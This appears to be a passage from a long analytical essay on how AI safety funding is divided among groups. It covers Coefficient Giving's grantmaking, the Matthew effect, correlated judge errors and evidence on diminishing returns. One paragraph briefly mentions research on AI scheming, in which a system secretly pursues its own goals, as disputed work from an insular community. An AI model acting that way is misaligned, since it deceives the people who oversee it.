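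The table shows how much money one of ten projects should get if it looks three times as good as each of the others. A threefold difference is roughly the gap between a top-1% physicist and a median one in the model of Sinatra and colleagues. The table first assumes that the funder knows the quality of each project exactly, and then that its estimates have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variation in them reflects real differences.

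| *a* | Leader's money relative to each other project, quality known | Leader's share of all money | Leader's money relative to each other project, reliability 0.5 | Leader's share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 times | 30% | 2 times | 18% |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 50% | 3 times | 25% |
| 0.8 | 243 times | 96% | 16 times | 63% |

The last two columns assume that quality and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal ratios. The funder should then expect the leader to be 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as good as the others, because a project that looks outstanding has probably been overestimated. Unreliable estimates greatly weaken the case for concentration, but the leader should still get most of the money if returns diminish slowly.

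So the argument doesn't require quality to vary as much as it does among startups, but it does require a high *a*, which also magnifies the effect of misjudging quality. When *a* is 0.8, overestimating a project's quality by 25% leads a funder to give it about three times as much as it should get relative to the others.

### Whether the leaders could use more

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a hiring post for Coefficient's AI teams, warned that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars idle for another year. A commenter who has sometimes been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling. He named five well-known organisations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could each use an extra $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient didn't just give them the money.

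The post's author, replying for Coefficient, gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. The group might want to depend less on Coefficient, have only recently become able to spend more, or be waiting for someone to investigate its renewal. It might also have uses for the money that would do some good, but not enough per dollar to meet Coefficient's standard. Only this last reason involves diminishing returns. The others would leave a leading group with less than its quality warrants, which would mean funding was spread too evenly. The author didn't discuss the five groups individually, so we can't tell from the reply which reason is most common.

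Stein-Perlman (2026), who works on prioritisation and advises donors, goes further in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, claiming that great opportunities are many times better than mediocre ones "even on the margin". Suppose a funder's bar, the least good it will accept per dollar, is one unit. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one that is ten times as good gains 9 million units. Spotting that a $1 million project is 1.5 times as good as the bar, and funding it, gains half a million, one-eighteenth as much.

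If money were already divided as well as possible, there would be no such differences at the margin, so Stein-Perlman's claim implies that somebody is getting too little. But he is mainly thinking of projects that nobody has found or started yet, so his example is a better argument for searching than for giving more to famous groups. He also warns that many of his observations are not based on experience, and that he lacks good feedback on how his choices turn out.

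### Finding proposals and making them better

Grantmakers who accept the premises tend to describe their work as a search. One who left Coefficient's AI governance team in 2026, after two and a half years there, made a low-confidence, 20-minute estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Manifund expects funders to give $1.852 billion in 2026, which would be $31 million to $62 million for each of those people.

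According to this former grantmaker, Coefficient's staff do much more than accept or reject applications. They suggest larger budgets or extra hires, tie later payments to milestones, and write plans for new organisations and look for people to found them. But the former grantmaker also regularly saw applications that might well have deserved funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

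Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, shows how a grantmaker can add more than money. Jason Gross asked Mendel, who works on Coefficient's technical safety team, for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged bigger plans over several conversations, then gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a startup that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should, and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their Y Combinator cohort. They say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

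The story supports the claim that skilled grantmakers find value they would miss by only reading applications. It also means that a proposal's quality depends partly on whether the applicant gets to talk with a grantmaker. Someone with an equally promising $10,000 request but no grantmaker to talk to would still be asking for $10,000. If funders give most of this help to people they already know, those people's proposals really will be better, and even a funder who judges all the final proposals fairly will favour them.

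Mendel also acknowledges that when Coefficient's team neglects a kind of work, it is often because the team has too little time to think about it or lacks "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". One of his colleagues wrote that without him, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for interpretability and theory. In late 2025 the team had three grant investigators and was on course to give more than $140 million that year. With so few people, how the team divides money between topics may depend on whom it happened to hire as well as on which topics are best.

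Mendel's team grew threefold in a year and made about three times as many grants, and he thinks the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If so, the field had plenty of good opportunities that the smaller team had missed. But Mendel is judging his own team's grants in a post meant to attract applicants. His colleague says new grantmakers mostly open up new areas, so the result doesn't show that the same groups could have absorbed three times the money.

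### The growth of MATS

The training programme MATS is one of Coefficient's favourite examples of a hit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the funder first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students connected to a Stanford initiative on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

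Coefficient's grants grew along with the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totalling $1,008,127 for the second cohort. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, a copy of a later grant record, lists $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, about 47 times the first grant per year. The wiki marks this entry as failing its source check, so the figure may be unreliable. The 2019 date is also doubtful, because Open Philanthropy's page on the second cohort mentions earlier support only from November 2021.

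Defenders of concentration can point out that Coefficient started small and gave much more once it had seen results. A funder that works this way can make many small grants and then move most of its money to the groups that do well, so it doesn't need to recognise the best groups at the start. Funding becomes concentrated as the evidence comes in. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a similar policy, with a special focus on "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers" when grants come up for renewal.

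But Berger uses the story to argue that many of Coefficient's best grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". A funder that insisted on a strong track record would have turned MATS down in its first year. Scaling up the winners therefore works only if somebody keeps funding groups that look unremarkable, and with so few grantmakers, it is hard to spare the staff time for small first grants. The results used to justify a larger grant can also be misleading. A programme that rejects at least 93% of its applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them little, because many would have found good jobs anyway.

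### Whether good proposals are scarce

Concentrated funding is justified if few groups merit it. The hiring post says many critical gaps remain for which Coefficient has received no good applications, so its staff now spend more time looking for founders. A member of the team behind grantmaking.ai told a prospective applicant in 2026 that there seemed to be plenty of funding and "not enough great applicants".

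That platform's open round doesn't settle the matter, because the budget alone could have limited it to the 33 applications it funded, however many good ones there were. The round had set aside $100,000 of its $1 million for commenters to distribute, and individual grants could be as large as $50,000.

The former Coefficient grantmaker disagrees that ideas are scarce, and says that neither money nor ideas are close to being the main constraint. Both accounts could be true if Coefficient lacks excellent proposals for the gaps it most wants to fill, while good proposals for other work go unread. But only a shortage of good proposals across the whole field would justify giving to so few groups, and applications are a poor measure of such a shortage when funders control who can apply. Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals to spend more time finding founders, so it will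 now hear from fewer people its staff don't already know.

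## The case that well-known people and ideas get more than their merit warrants

People who think AI safety overrates its well-known names argue that funders and readers treat reputation as stronger evidence than it is, and that the error compounds. This could be true even if the leading groups are good. Part of a group's reputation comes from grants it has already won, so a funder who relies on it may be counting one lucky decision several times. Funders also learn more from funding a weak group than from leaving a good one unfunded, because they eventually see the weak group's poor results but never find out what the good group would have done.

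### Merton and the Matthew effect

The idea goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly observed that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable contributions. This happened mainly when a famous scientist and a junior one wrote a paper together, or when scientists of very different rank independently made the same discovery. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He trusted the laureates' testimony partly because they benefited from the pattern.

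Merton thought the effect had benefits as well as harms. A chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name was a quick guide to what deserved attention. A discovery therefore spreads faster when its author is famous, which helps science but hurts the unknown scientist who found the same thing. A programme officer with too little time to assess every candidate faces a similar trade-off.

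Merton described a "cumulative advantage" in research funding. Universities with a record of excellence received far more money, and their prestige attracted the most promising students, who improved the record further. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the universities' advantages and how much from merit, since the best students may have chosen the best departments. Merton also wrote that leading universities were good at spotting exceptional scientists early, and he cited research on American physicists which found that the quality of their work earned recognition more often than the quantity.

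Merton's most useful idea for grantmaking may be the "41st chair", named for the French Academy, which had only forty seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière or Proust. A fixed number of places shuts out people as good as those inside, even if the judges make no mistakes. Grantmaking.ai's open round had a fixed budget, so it may well have rejected proposals as good as those it funded. Unlike a novelist, who can keep writing after being rejected, a research group that is turned down may have nothing to show the next funder.

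Merton had little evidence on whether gatekeepers favour famous names. He told of a committee that rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. But he called this part of the subject "largely a matter of anecdote and heavily motivated gossip". Later researchers tested for this bias by hiding or changing authors' names.

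### How two equal groups drift apart

A simple model shows how large a lead luck alone can give one group over another. Suppose groups A and B are equally good and have one grant each. Every new grant goes to one of them with probability equal to its share of all grants so far. Each group therefore has a 1/2 chance of winning the first new grant. If A wins it, A has two of the three grants and wins the next one with probability 2/3. After two new grants, A leads three to one with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, B leads by the same margin with probability 1/3, and they are level with probability 1/3.

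The same is true after any number of new grants. Each order in which A wins *k* of *n* new grants has probability *k*!(*n*−*k*)!/(*n*+1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n*−*k*)!) such orders. The probability that A wins *k* of the grants is the product of the two, 1/(*n*+1), which doesn't depend on *k*.

In the long run, A's share is therefore equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. It ends up below 25% a quarter of the time and above 75% another quarter, so half the time one group gets at least three-quarters of the grants, though neither is better. The Herfindahl index averages 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the equal split that merit would warrant.

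Once A's share settles at, say, 80%, A keeps winning about 80% of new grants, and anyone who studied the records would conclude that past success predicts future success very well. Coefficient Giving regards this as one of its most consistent findings. But if it judges performance partly by how much a group has grown or raised, the model would produce the same finding even if the groups were equal in merit. Results that don't depend on funding would be better evidence of merit.

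How much luck matters depends on how long the groups' records are when the process begins:

| Grants each group starts with | Chance that one group ends with at least three-quarters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 10 | 2% |

Early luck matters most in a young field, where the first few grants make up a recipient's whole track record. This is true of much of AI safety, where many of the largest recipients of funding are only a few years old.

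The outcome also depends on how strongly funders respond to a group's record. If the chance of winning is proportional to the square of a group's past grants, one group eventually wins every new grant, whereas if it is proportional to the square root, the two groups end up with equal shares. So the model shows only that equal groups could have ended up with unequal funding, and someone would still have to measure how much weight AI safety funders give to past grants.

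The process can do harm even when the groups are not equal. Suppose A is 10% better, and funders accordingly give each of A's past grants 10% more weight. A's share then gradually approaches 100%, although the square-root rule for diminishing returns would give it only 55%. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* makes a similar, non-quantitative argument that some Matthew effect is appropriate because better researchers should win more often, but that feedback can amplify real differences beyond what they justify.

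### Applicants just above and just below the line

People who keep winning grants may be better than the rest, or their first grant may have helped them win the others. Comparing applicants who barely won with those who barely lost can separate these explanations, because the two groups should differ in little except the result.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers in a Dutch scheme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each. They could do this because the Dutch research council scores applicants and funds everyone above a cutoff.

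| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 without counting the first grant. That gap was 40% of the funding difference between the best and worst applicants. But the narrow winners did not have measurably more publications or citations than the narrow losers, so the first grant brought them more money without measurably better research. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants with neighbouring ranks had similar chances of winning later grants, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

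Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for a mid-career grant. Of those who did, 25% got one, compared with 44% of the narrow winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap. Some of the rest may have arisen because the earlier grant impressed reviewers. But Bol and colleagues point out that winners also had more time and money to write a good second proposal. That would make their proposals better, although the advantage would have come from luck in the first round.

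A larger replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, found a smaller effect. It covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early-career grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants.

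The replication's second method used every applicant and estimated each one's quality from review scores and citations. For someone of average quality, winning raised the chance of applying again within five years from 29% to 36%, but it did not raise reviewers' scores. One referee called the overall evidence for a Matthew effect very strong, while another noted that the researchers followed people only if they reapplied to the same funder.

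Most of the Matthew effect seems to come from rejected applicants who stop applying, rather than from reviewers who favour well-known people. Giving up may be even more common in AI safety, because a new nonprofit without a grant may have to close, whereas most of the Dutch applicants who stopped applying had stayed in academia. It is less clear that the finding about reviewers applies to AI safety, because a programme officer at Coefficient can decide whom to approach, while a judge on a scored panel has little freedom.

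Studies of medical research in Britain and the United States disagree about how long the advantage lasts. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of UK Medical Research Council awards with 406 applicants who failed at the last stage. They weighted the groups to match on age, publications, earlier funding and other characteristics. The winners later raised much more research money, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. However, women who won were cited more than women who lost.

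Weighting can balance only recorded characteristics, and the Council's panel may have seen real differences between the proposals that were not recorded. The researchers also left out 45 losers who had won an early-career award elsewhere, which makes the remaining losers look less successful than losers in general.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that applicants who barely missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health received $0.29 million less from the agency over the next five years than those who barely won, but that the difference disappeared in the five years after that. Biomedical researchers can usually rely on a university post while they wait for funding. In a field where one funder supplies half the money or more, a rejected group may not last long enough to catch up.

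### Success given at random

Experimenters can avoid the problem of hidden differences by handing out success themselves. Arnout van de Rijt, one of the researchers behind the Dutch study, and three colleagues did this in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). They gave money, good ratings, awards or endorsements to arbitrarily chosen people and projects, which then did better than similar ones that had received nothing. But larger gifts brought little more success than small ones. In the two-group model's terms, the feedback was weaker than proportional, so a lucky start helped but did not lead to a runaway advantage.

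The same seems to be true of attention, at least when it increases. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published in 2013. They randomly gave more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit an initial upvote, an initial downvote or neither. Comments given an upvote were more likely to get further upvotes. Comments given a downvote attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, apparently because readers were correcting unfair criticism, and they ended up about level with the comments the researchers had left alone.

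Much of the debate about AI safety happens on LessWrong and similar forums, where votes affect what people see. A well-known author's followers are likely to read and upvote a new post within hours, and the experiment suggests that those first votes bring in more. If readers correct undeserved downvotes but not undeserved upvotes, such forums will tend to overrate ideas more than they underrate them. But the experiment measured votes on comments, not whether votes change what researchers work on or what funders pay for, and specialists may follow the crowd less.

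### Who gets a hearing

Complaints within AI safety are mostly about who gets considered at all. One writer argued in 2026 that funders look for a publication record, a recognised institution and a reputation in their own circles. The writer said funders should ask whether a person's work is valuable, instead of whether they can verify the person through channels they trust. The writer had in mind people in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi and Jakarta who draft governance frameworks or run AI literacy programmes without pay. The writer also predicted that, as funding grows, the new money will go to groups that are already funded.

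The essay gives no figures on rejected applicants and no example of a good proposal that failed for lack of credentials, so it is only testimony. The mechanism is still plausible where programme officers draw up their own lists of candidates.

Grantmakers would answer that knowing applicants gives them evidence a form can't, because they have seen how those people handle setbacks and whether they finished their last project. Knowing them also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that dealing with someone he already knows is "so much easier" than vetting a stranger from scratch.

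On small grants, funding an acquaintance can save a large share of the money. If checking an acquaintance takes two hours, checking a stranger takes twenty, and staff time costs $100 an hour, the check costs 2% of a $10,000 grant for the acquaintance and 20% for the stranger. The funder could then reasonably prefer an acquaintance's slightly weaker proposal. But which applicants cost more to check depends on whom the funder happens to know. The money still ends up more concentrated than proposal quality warrants, for the same reason that a shortage of grantmakers concentrates it.

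Funders also defend their networks by saying that open calls take too much staff time. Even at half an hour per application, reading grantmaking.ai's 581 applications would take one person more than seven weeks. This is a fair reason for a stretched team to close a call, but when the grants are small, a short form like BlueDot Impact's can reduce the time needed.

### Grantmakers who share a background

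One complaint is that funders hire too many people like themselves. In mid-2025, the head of an advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund used public biographies to tally the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at the five largest institutional funders. He was trying to explain why those funders supported about three times as much research as political advocacy.

He found one person who clearly had expertise in advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. Counting each borderline case as half an expert and each person with a little experience as 15% of one, he got the equivalent of five advocacy experts. By similar reasoning, he counted 19 people with a research background, almost four times as many. He also found nobody who had made grants at a traditional philanthropy.

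The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on his weights. Treating all five borderline cases as full advocates lowers it to about two to one, and counting only the clear cases on each side raises it to fifteen to one. He relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles and staff pages, left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders, and allowed for jobs that Longview Philanthropy had not yet filled. Researchers outnumber advocates in all of these counts, but several of the teams have grown since.

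The count doesn't show that shared background caused the funding pattern. A funder that believed research mattered most would hire researchers and fund research even without favouritism. He thought he had ruled out the objective reasons for preferring research, but the funders dispute this, and his own group had lost out.

Grantmakers corrected some of his facts before he published, and most of the funders at least occasionally consult political specialists outside their staff. He doubted that this advice helped much, because some of the advisers were quite junior and grantmakers could ignore them without consequence. Funders also have rules for personal ties. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund described recusal as definite for romantic partners, very likely for housemates or colleagues, and probable for close friends, with disclosure for most other relationships. These rules deal with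 favours to particular people, but they don't help if everyone on a team finds the same kind of proposal convincing, a danger that Karnofsky recognised in *Hits-based Giving* in 2016.

### A field that talks to itself

Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient, argued more broadly in late 2025 that AI safety researchers had built a separate community that trains newcomers, finds funding and publishes without much contact with outsiders. Many of them live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and friendships and relationships connect people at funders, nonprofits and AI companies. In such a small group, a few ideas can come to dominate because people keep hearing them from one another.

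The main example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Some language-processing researchers complained that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. Other researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to ape-language research fifty years ago. They observed that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers reporting such behaviour.

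If they are right, ten papers that agree may amount to far fewer than ten independent judgements. That is a good reason to give less weight to agreement within the community, but it doesn't show that the papers are wrong.

Most of this evidence consists of interviews and opinions, and the available counts are mixed. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, which supports the complaint. Silva found 761 interpretability papers at leading conferences, so at least some interpretability researchers do submit their work to outside reviewers. But Silva's category is broader than mechanistic interpretability and may include many people with no connection to the community that Transformer described.

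The insiders' main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. Academics also kept their distance at first, so the community had to fund and publish its own work. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

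These are reasons to skip a slow journal, but they don't explain why researchers should avoid critics altogether. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing in mainstream venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

### Work on tractable problems

Attention can also go to the wrong ideas without anyone favouring a famous person. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this has happened in most of the field. He compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

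In one of Wentworth's invented examples, two newcomers get short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its sensors and outputs might mislead people. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and switches to another subject. Bob works on debate between models. He soon has some small results that everyone can see, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results will help humanity survive.

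Differences in how long people stay compound over time. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that each year 70% of the first group and 20% of the second give up or lose their funding. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one. Newcomers will then find plenty of mentors for the easy problem and very few for the hard one.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which is that people who glimpse a hard problem see nowhere to start, turn away from it, and then find a reason why an easier version is worth doing. He also suspects AI companies of adopting whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the present one.

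Wentworth offers no data for any of this, and he assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things. The selection argument doesn't establish that, as he acknowledges, because the easy problems might also be the right ones. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, since working on a problem that nobody can make progress on does no good. The same reviewer said Wentworth was mistaken about the technical background of people in MATS.

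Another critic recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and that an important paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed at first. These examples support the general complaint because they suggest that attention may still be a poor guide to merit. But the people who dismissed that work also thought that scaling up was a shallow trick that avoided the real problem, and Wentworth could be making the same mistake about current alignment methods.

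In that exchange, Wentworth said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. He thought most of the work was poor but the pressures on it were not too bad. His concession is significant because interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count.

His proposal would also make merit harder to judge. Theoretical alignment work shows few early signs of leading to anything useful, and one commenter who sympathised with the proposal admitted not knowing how funders should choose among people whose work may be hard to assess for years. Without results to examine, funders would probably have to rely even more on reputation.

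## The case for spreading money even if the leading groups are the best

Someone can believe that the best-funded groups deserve their reputation and still think they get too much of the money. One reason is that if funders all make the same mistakes, a good proposal that one of them rejects is likely to be rejected by the others too, however many funders there are. Another is that an extra million dollars may do less for a group that already has fifty million than for a slightly weaker group that has one million. Both reasons can hold even if funders aren't biased towards well-known names, so people who hold this view can accept much of what grantmakers claim about their own judgement.

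### Shared mistakes

Suppose *n* judges each estimate how good a proposal is, and each judge's error has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the average estimate has variance σ²/*n*. But if any two judges' errors correlate at ρ, the sum of the errors has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n*−1)ρσ², where the first part comes from the judges individually and the second from pairs of judges erring together. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the average:

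σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/*n*).

Adding judges shrinks the second term but leaves ρ where it is. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent judges who would do equally well:

| Correlation between errors | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of ten judges have a correlation of 0.6, the ten are worth about 1.6 independent judges, and hiring ninety more like them adds only 0.1. One newcomer who is just as accurate but errs independently adds 1.0, provided the newcomer's opinion gets about 39% of the weight. Even an independent newcomer whose typical error is three times as large adds slightly more than the ninety. By this reasoning, where new grantmakers come from matters a lot in a field that is short of them. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving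 has 43 people on AI-focused teams, who would also be worth about 1.6 independent judges if their errors had a correlation of 0.6.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation between errors for AI safety grantmakers. It could well be high, because the major funders broadly share a concern with losing control of advanced AI, and some of the same people advise several of them. But agreement between funders doesn't show that it is high, because accurate judges also agree. The formula covers only their errors, which nobody can observe without knowing how good the proposals were.

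Separate funders also decide alone rather than averaging their opinions, so an applicant needs only one of them to say yes. If three funders would each wrongly reject a good proposal half the time, and their errors are independent, all three will reject it 12.5% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, that rises to 50%, the same as with a single funder.

Coefficient Giving itself argued for more funders in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), on the grounds that "others can correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. If Coefficient had been the only funder, its delay would have held up the whole field.

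### What the main donor leaves out

Other gaps are deliberate. Benjamin Todd, Daniel's co-author on the review of performance differences, wrote in early 2025 that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most agent foundations research fell below Coefficient's standard. Many think tanks outside the United States also went without funding because they didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

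American private foundations also can't legally pay for political campaigns and face tight limits on supporting lobbying, so a foundation that thought a campaign was the best use of its money would still have to leave the funding to individual donors.

Each exclusion may be reasonable, but together they leave many groups competing for what Todd guessed was only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He had just been an evaluator in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, and estimated that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as others to get funded in it. A donor as good as Good Ventures at judging proposals could therefore do more good per dollar by funding the groups that Good Ventures excluded.

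Todd was also worried about the groups that Good Ventures did fund. He wrote that they often got 80% of their money from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". If Good Ventures withdrew from such a group, the other donors would have to give five times as much to keep its budget level. Few groups could arrange that before they ran out of cash, so a change of priorities at one foundation could close an organisation even if the quality of its work had not fallen.

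Coefficient gives a higher estimate than Todd of what outside donors can achieve. It said it could typically offer them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones Good Ventures still makes. If that is right, the money is badly divided. Under the square-root rule for diminishing returns, a group should have four times its present budget if its next dollar does twice as much good as a dollar elsewhere, and 25 times its present budget if that dollar does five times as much good.

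The estimate deserves some caution, since Coefficient was trying to attract donors and hasn't published the grants behind it. It also includes benefits of having more funders that would exist even if Coefficient had judged every group correctly. Coefficient pointed out that in policy work, a dollar's effect depends on who gives it. A conservative group is more persuasive if its funders are identifiably conservative, and a group working on European policy is more persuasive if its funders are European. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees also want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another dollar.

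Some of the gaps may have narrowed since, because other funders are growing and several new ones have a clear niche. Astralis Foundation concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. The GTR AI Safety Fund supports individuals and young organisations anywhere, and its German founder has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

Moskovitz's own money has also begun to reach people whom Good Ventures had stopped supporting. He helps fund Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of LessWrong launched. Its fifteen evaluators include Habryka and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So a donor can remain one of the largest funders and still widen the set of judges by letting different people spend the money.

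### What the next dollar buys

The argument from diminishing returns is that extra money achieves less the more a recipient already has. Most of the evidence comes from university science, where researchers have compared the size of grants with what the winners publish. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers. Nineteen studies related grant size to performance, and in 17 of them larger grants brought less output, no more output, or gains that levelled off or shrank beyond a certain size. In the other two, more money brought more output, but the researchers didn't check whether the gains levelled off or shrank beyond a certain size.

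Returns fall at very different funding levels across studies. According to *Research groups*, Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), found that output per laboratory peaked at about $750,000 a year. Another study in the review, of 1,755 mental health grants, found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million. Very small grants did badly as well. In an article for Research Professional News, Aagaard and colleagues called the results "not clear-cut".

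In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared four years of funding with four measures of impact for 374 Canadian researchers who won grants from the same national council in 2002. They assumed that impact grows with funding to the power *b*, which corresponds to *a* in the earlier rule for dividing money. A value of 1 would mean that returns don't diminish.

| Estimated *b* | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
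|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the most-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie concluded that many small grants achieve more than a few big ones. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because five of the twelve estimates, including all three for citations, are statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value at which impact rises in proportion to funding. Funding also explained little of the variation in impact between researchers, at most 28%.

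Hits-based giving, which bets on a few breakthroughs, can be a reason to fund more people. The study found that a researcher with twice the average grant could expect a best paper with 58% more citations than the best paper of someone with an average grant. But researchers vary so much that the better of two people's best papers usually gets more citations than one person's. On average, the well-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair who each had half as much money, and two small grants produced 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant.

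But that comparison treats the researchers as interchangeable. If a funder can tell that one is three times as good as the others, it should give that person about six times as much money as each of the others when *b* is 0.40, and almost a hundred times as much when *b* is 0.76. Fortin and Currie's results are mixed on whether funders can identify better researchers. Researchers whose grants grew didn't go on to achieve more, which suggests that the council wasn't good at predicting who would. Yet the best predictor of a researcher's later impact was earlier impact, so track records contained useful information that the council didn't exploit when it awarded larger grants.

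An NIH study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018), examined the same question for whole institutions. Applicants from prestigious institutions were 65% more likely to succeed and received awards 50% larger, while less prestigious institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar. If returns follow the same power law everywhere, the best division of money leaves every recipient with the same output per dollar, because better recipients get more money until their advantage per dollar is gone. A 65% gap would mean the prestigious institutions had been funded well past that point, if papers were all that mattered and cost the same to produce. But an institution that runs large clinical trials will publish fewer papers per dollar for good reasons.

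Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure new ideas instead of citations. They examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. For each grant, they counted how often the lead researcher's papers over the next six years used "emerging keywords", subject terms among the fastest-growing 5% in a given year. Researchers with larger grants used more of these terms, but not in proportion to the money. Total output kept pace with total spending for grants of up to 5 million yen, roughly $45,000 at the exchange rates of the period, and fell behind above that. (The paper's abstract gives the limit per year, though the text treats it as a total.)

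Two features of the study's design favour small grants. Large grants tend to pay for several research groups, but Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the lead researcher's papers, as they acknowledge. They also credited each grant with everything its lead researcher published, including work funded by other sources. The grants didn't cover the lead researchers' own salaries. A $20,000 grant to a professor who already has a salary and a laboratory will look very efficient if it is credited with six years of papers that would mostly have appeared without it.

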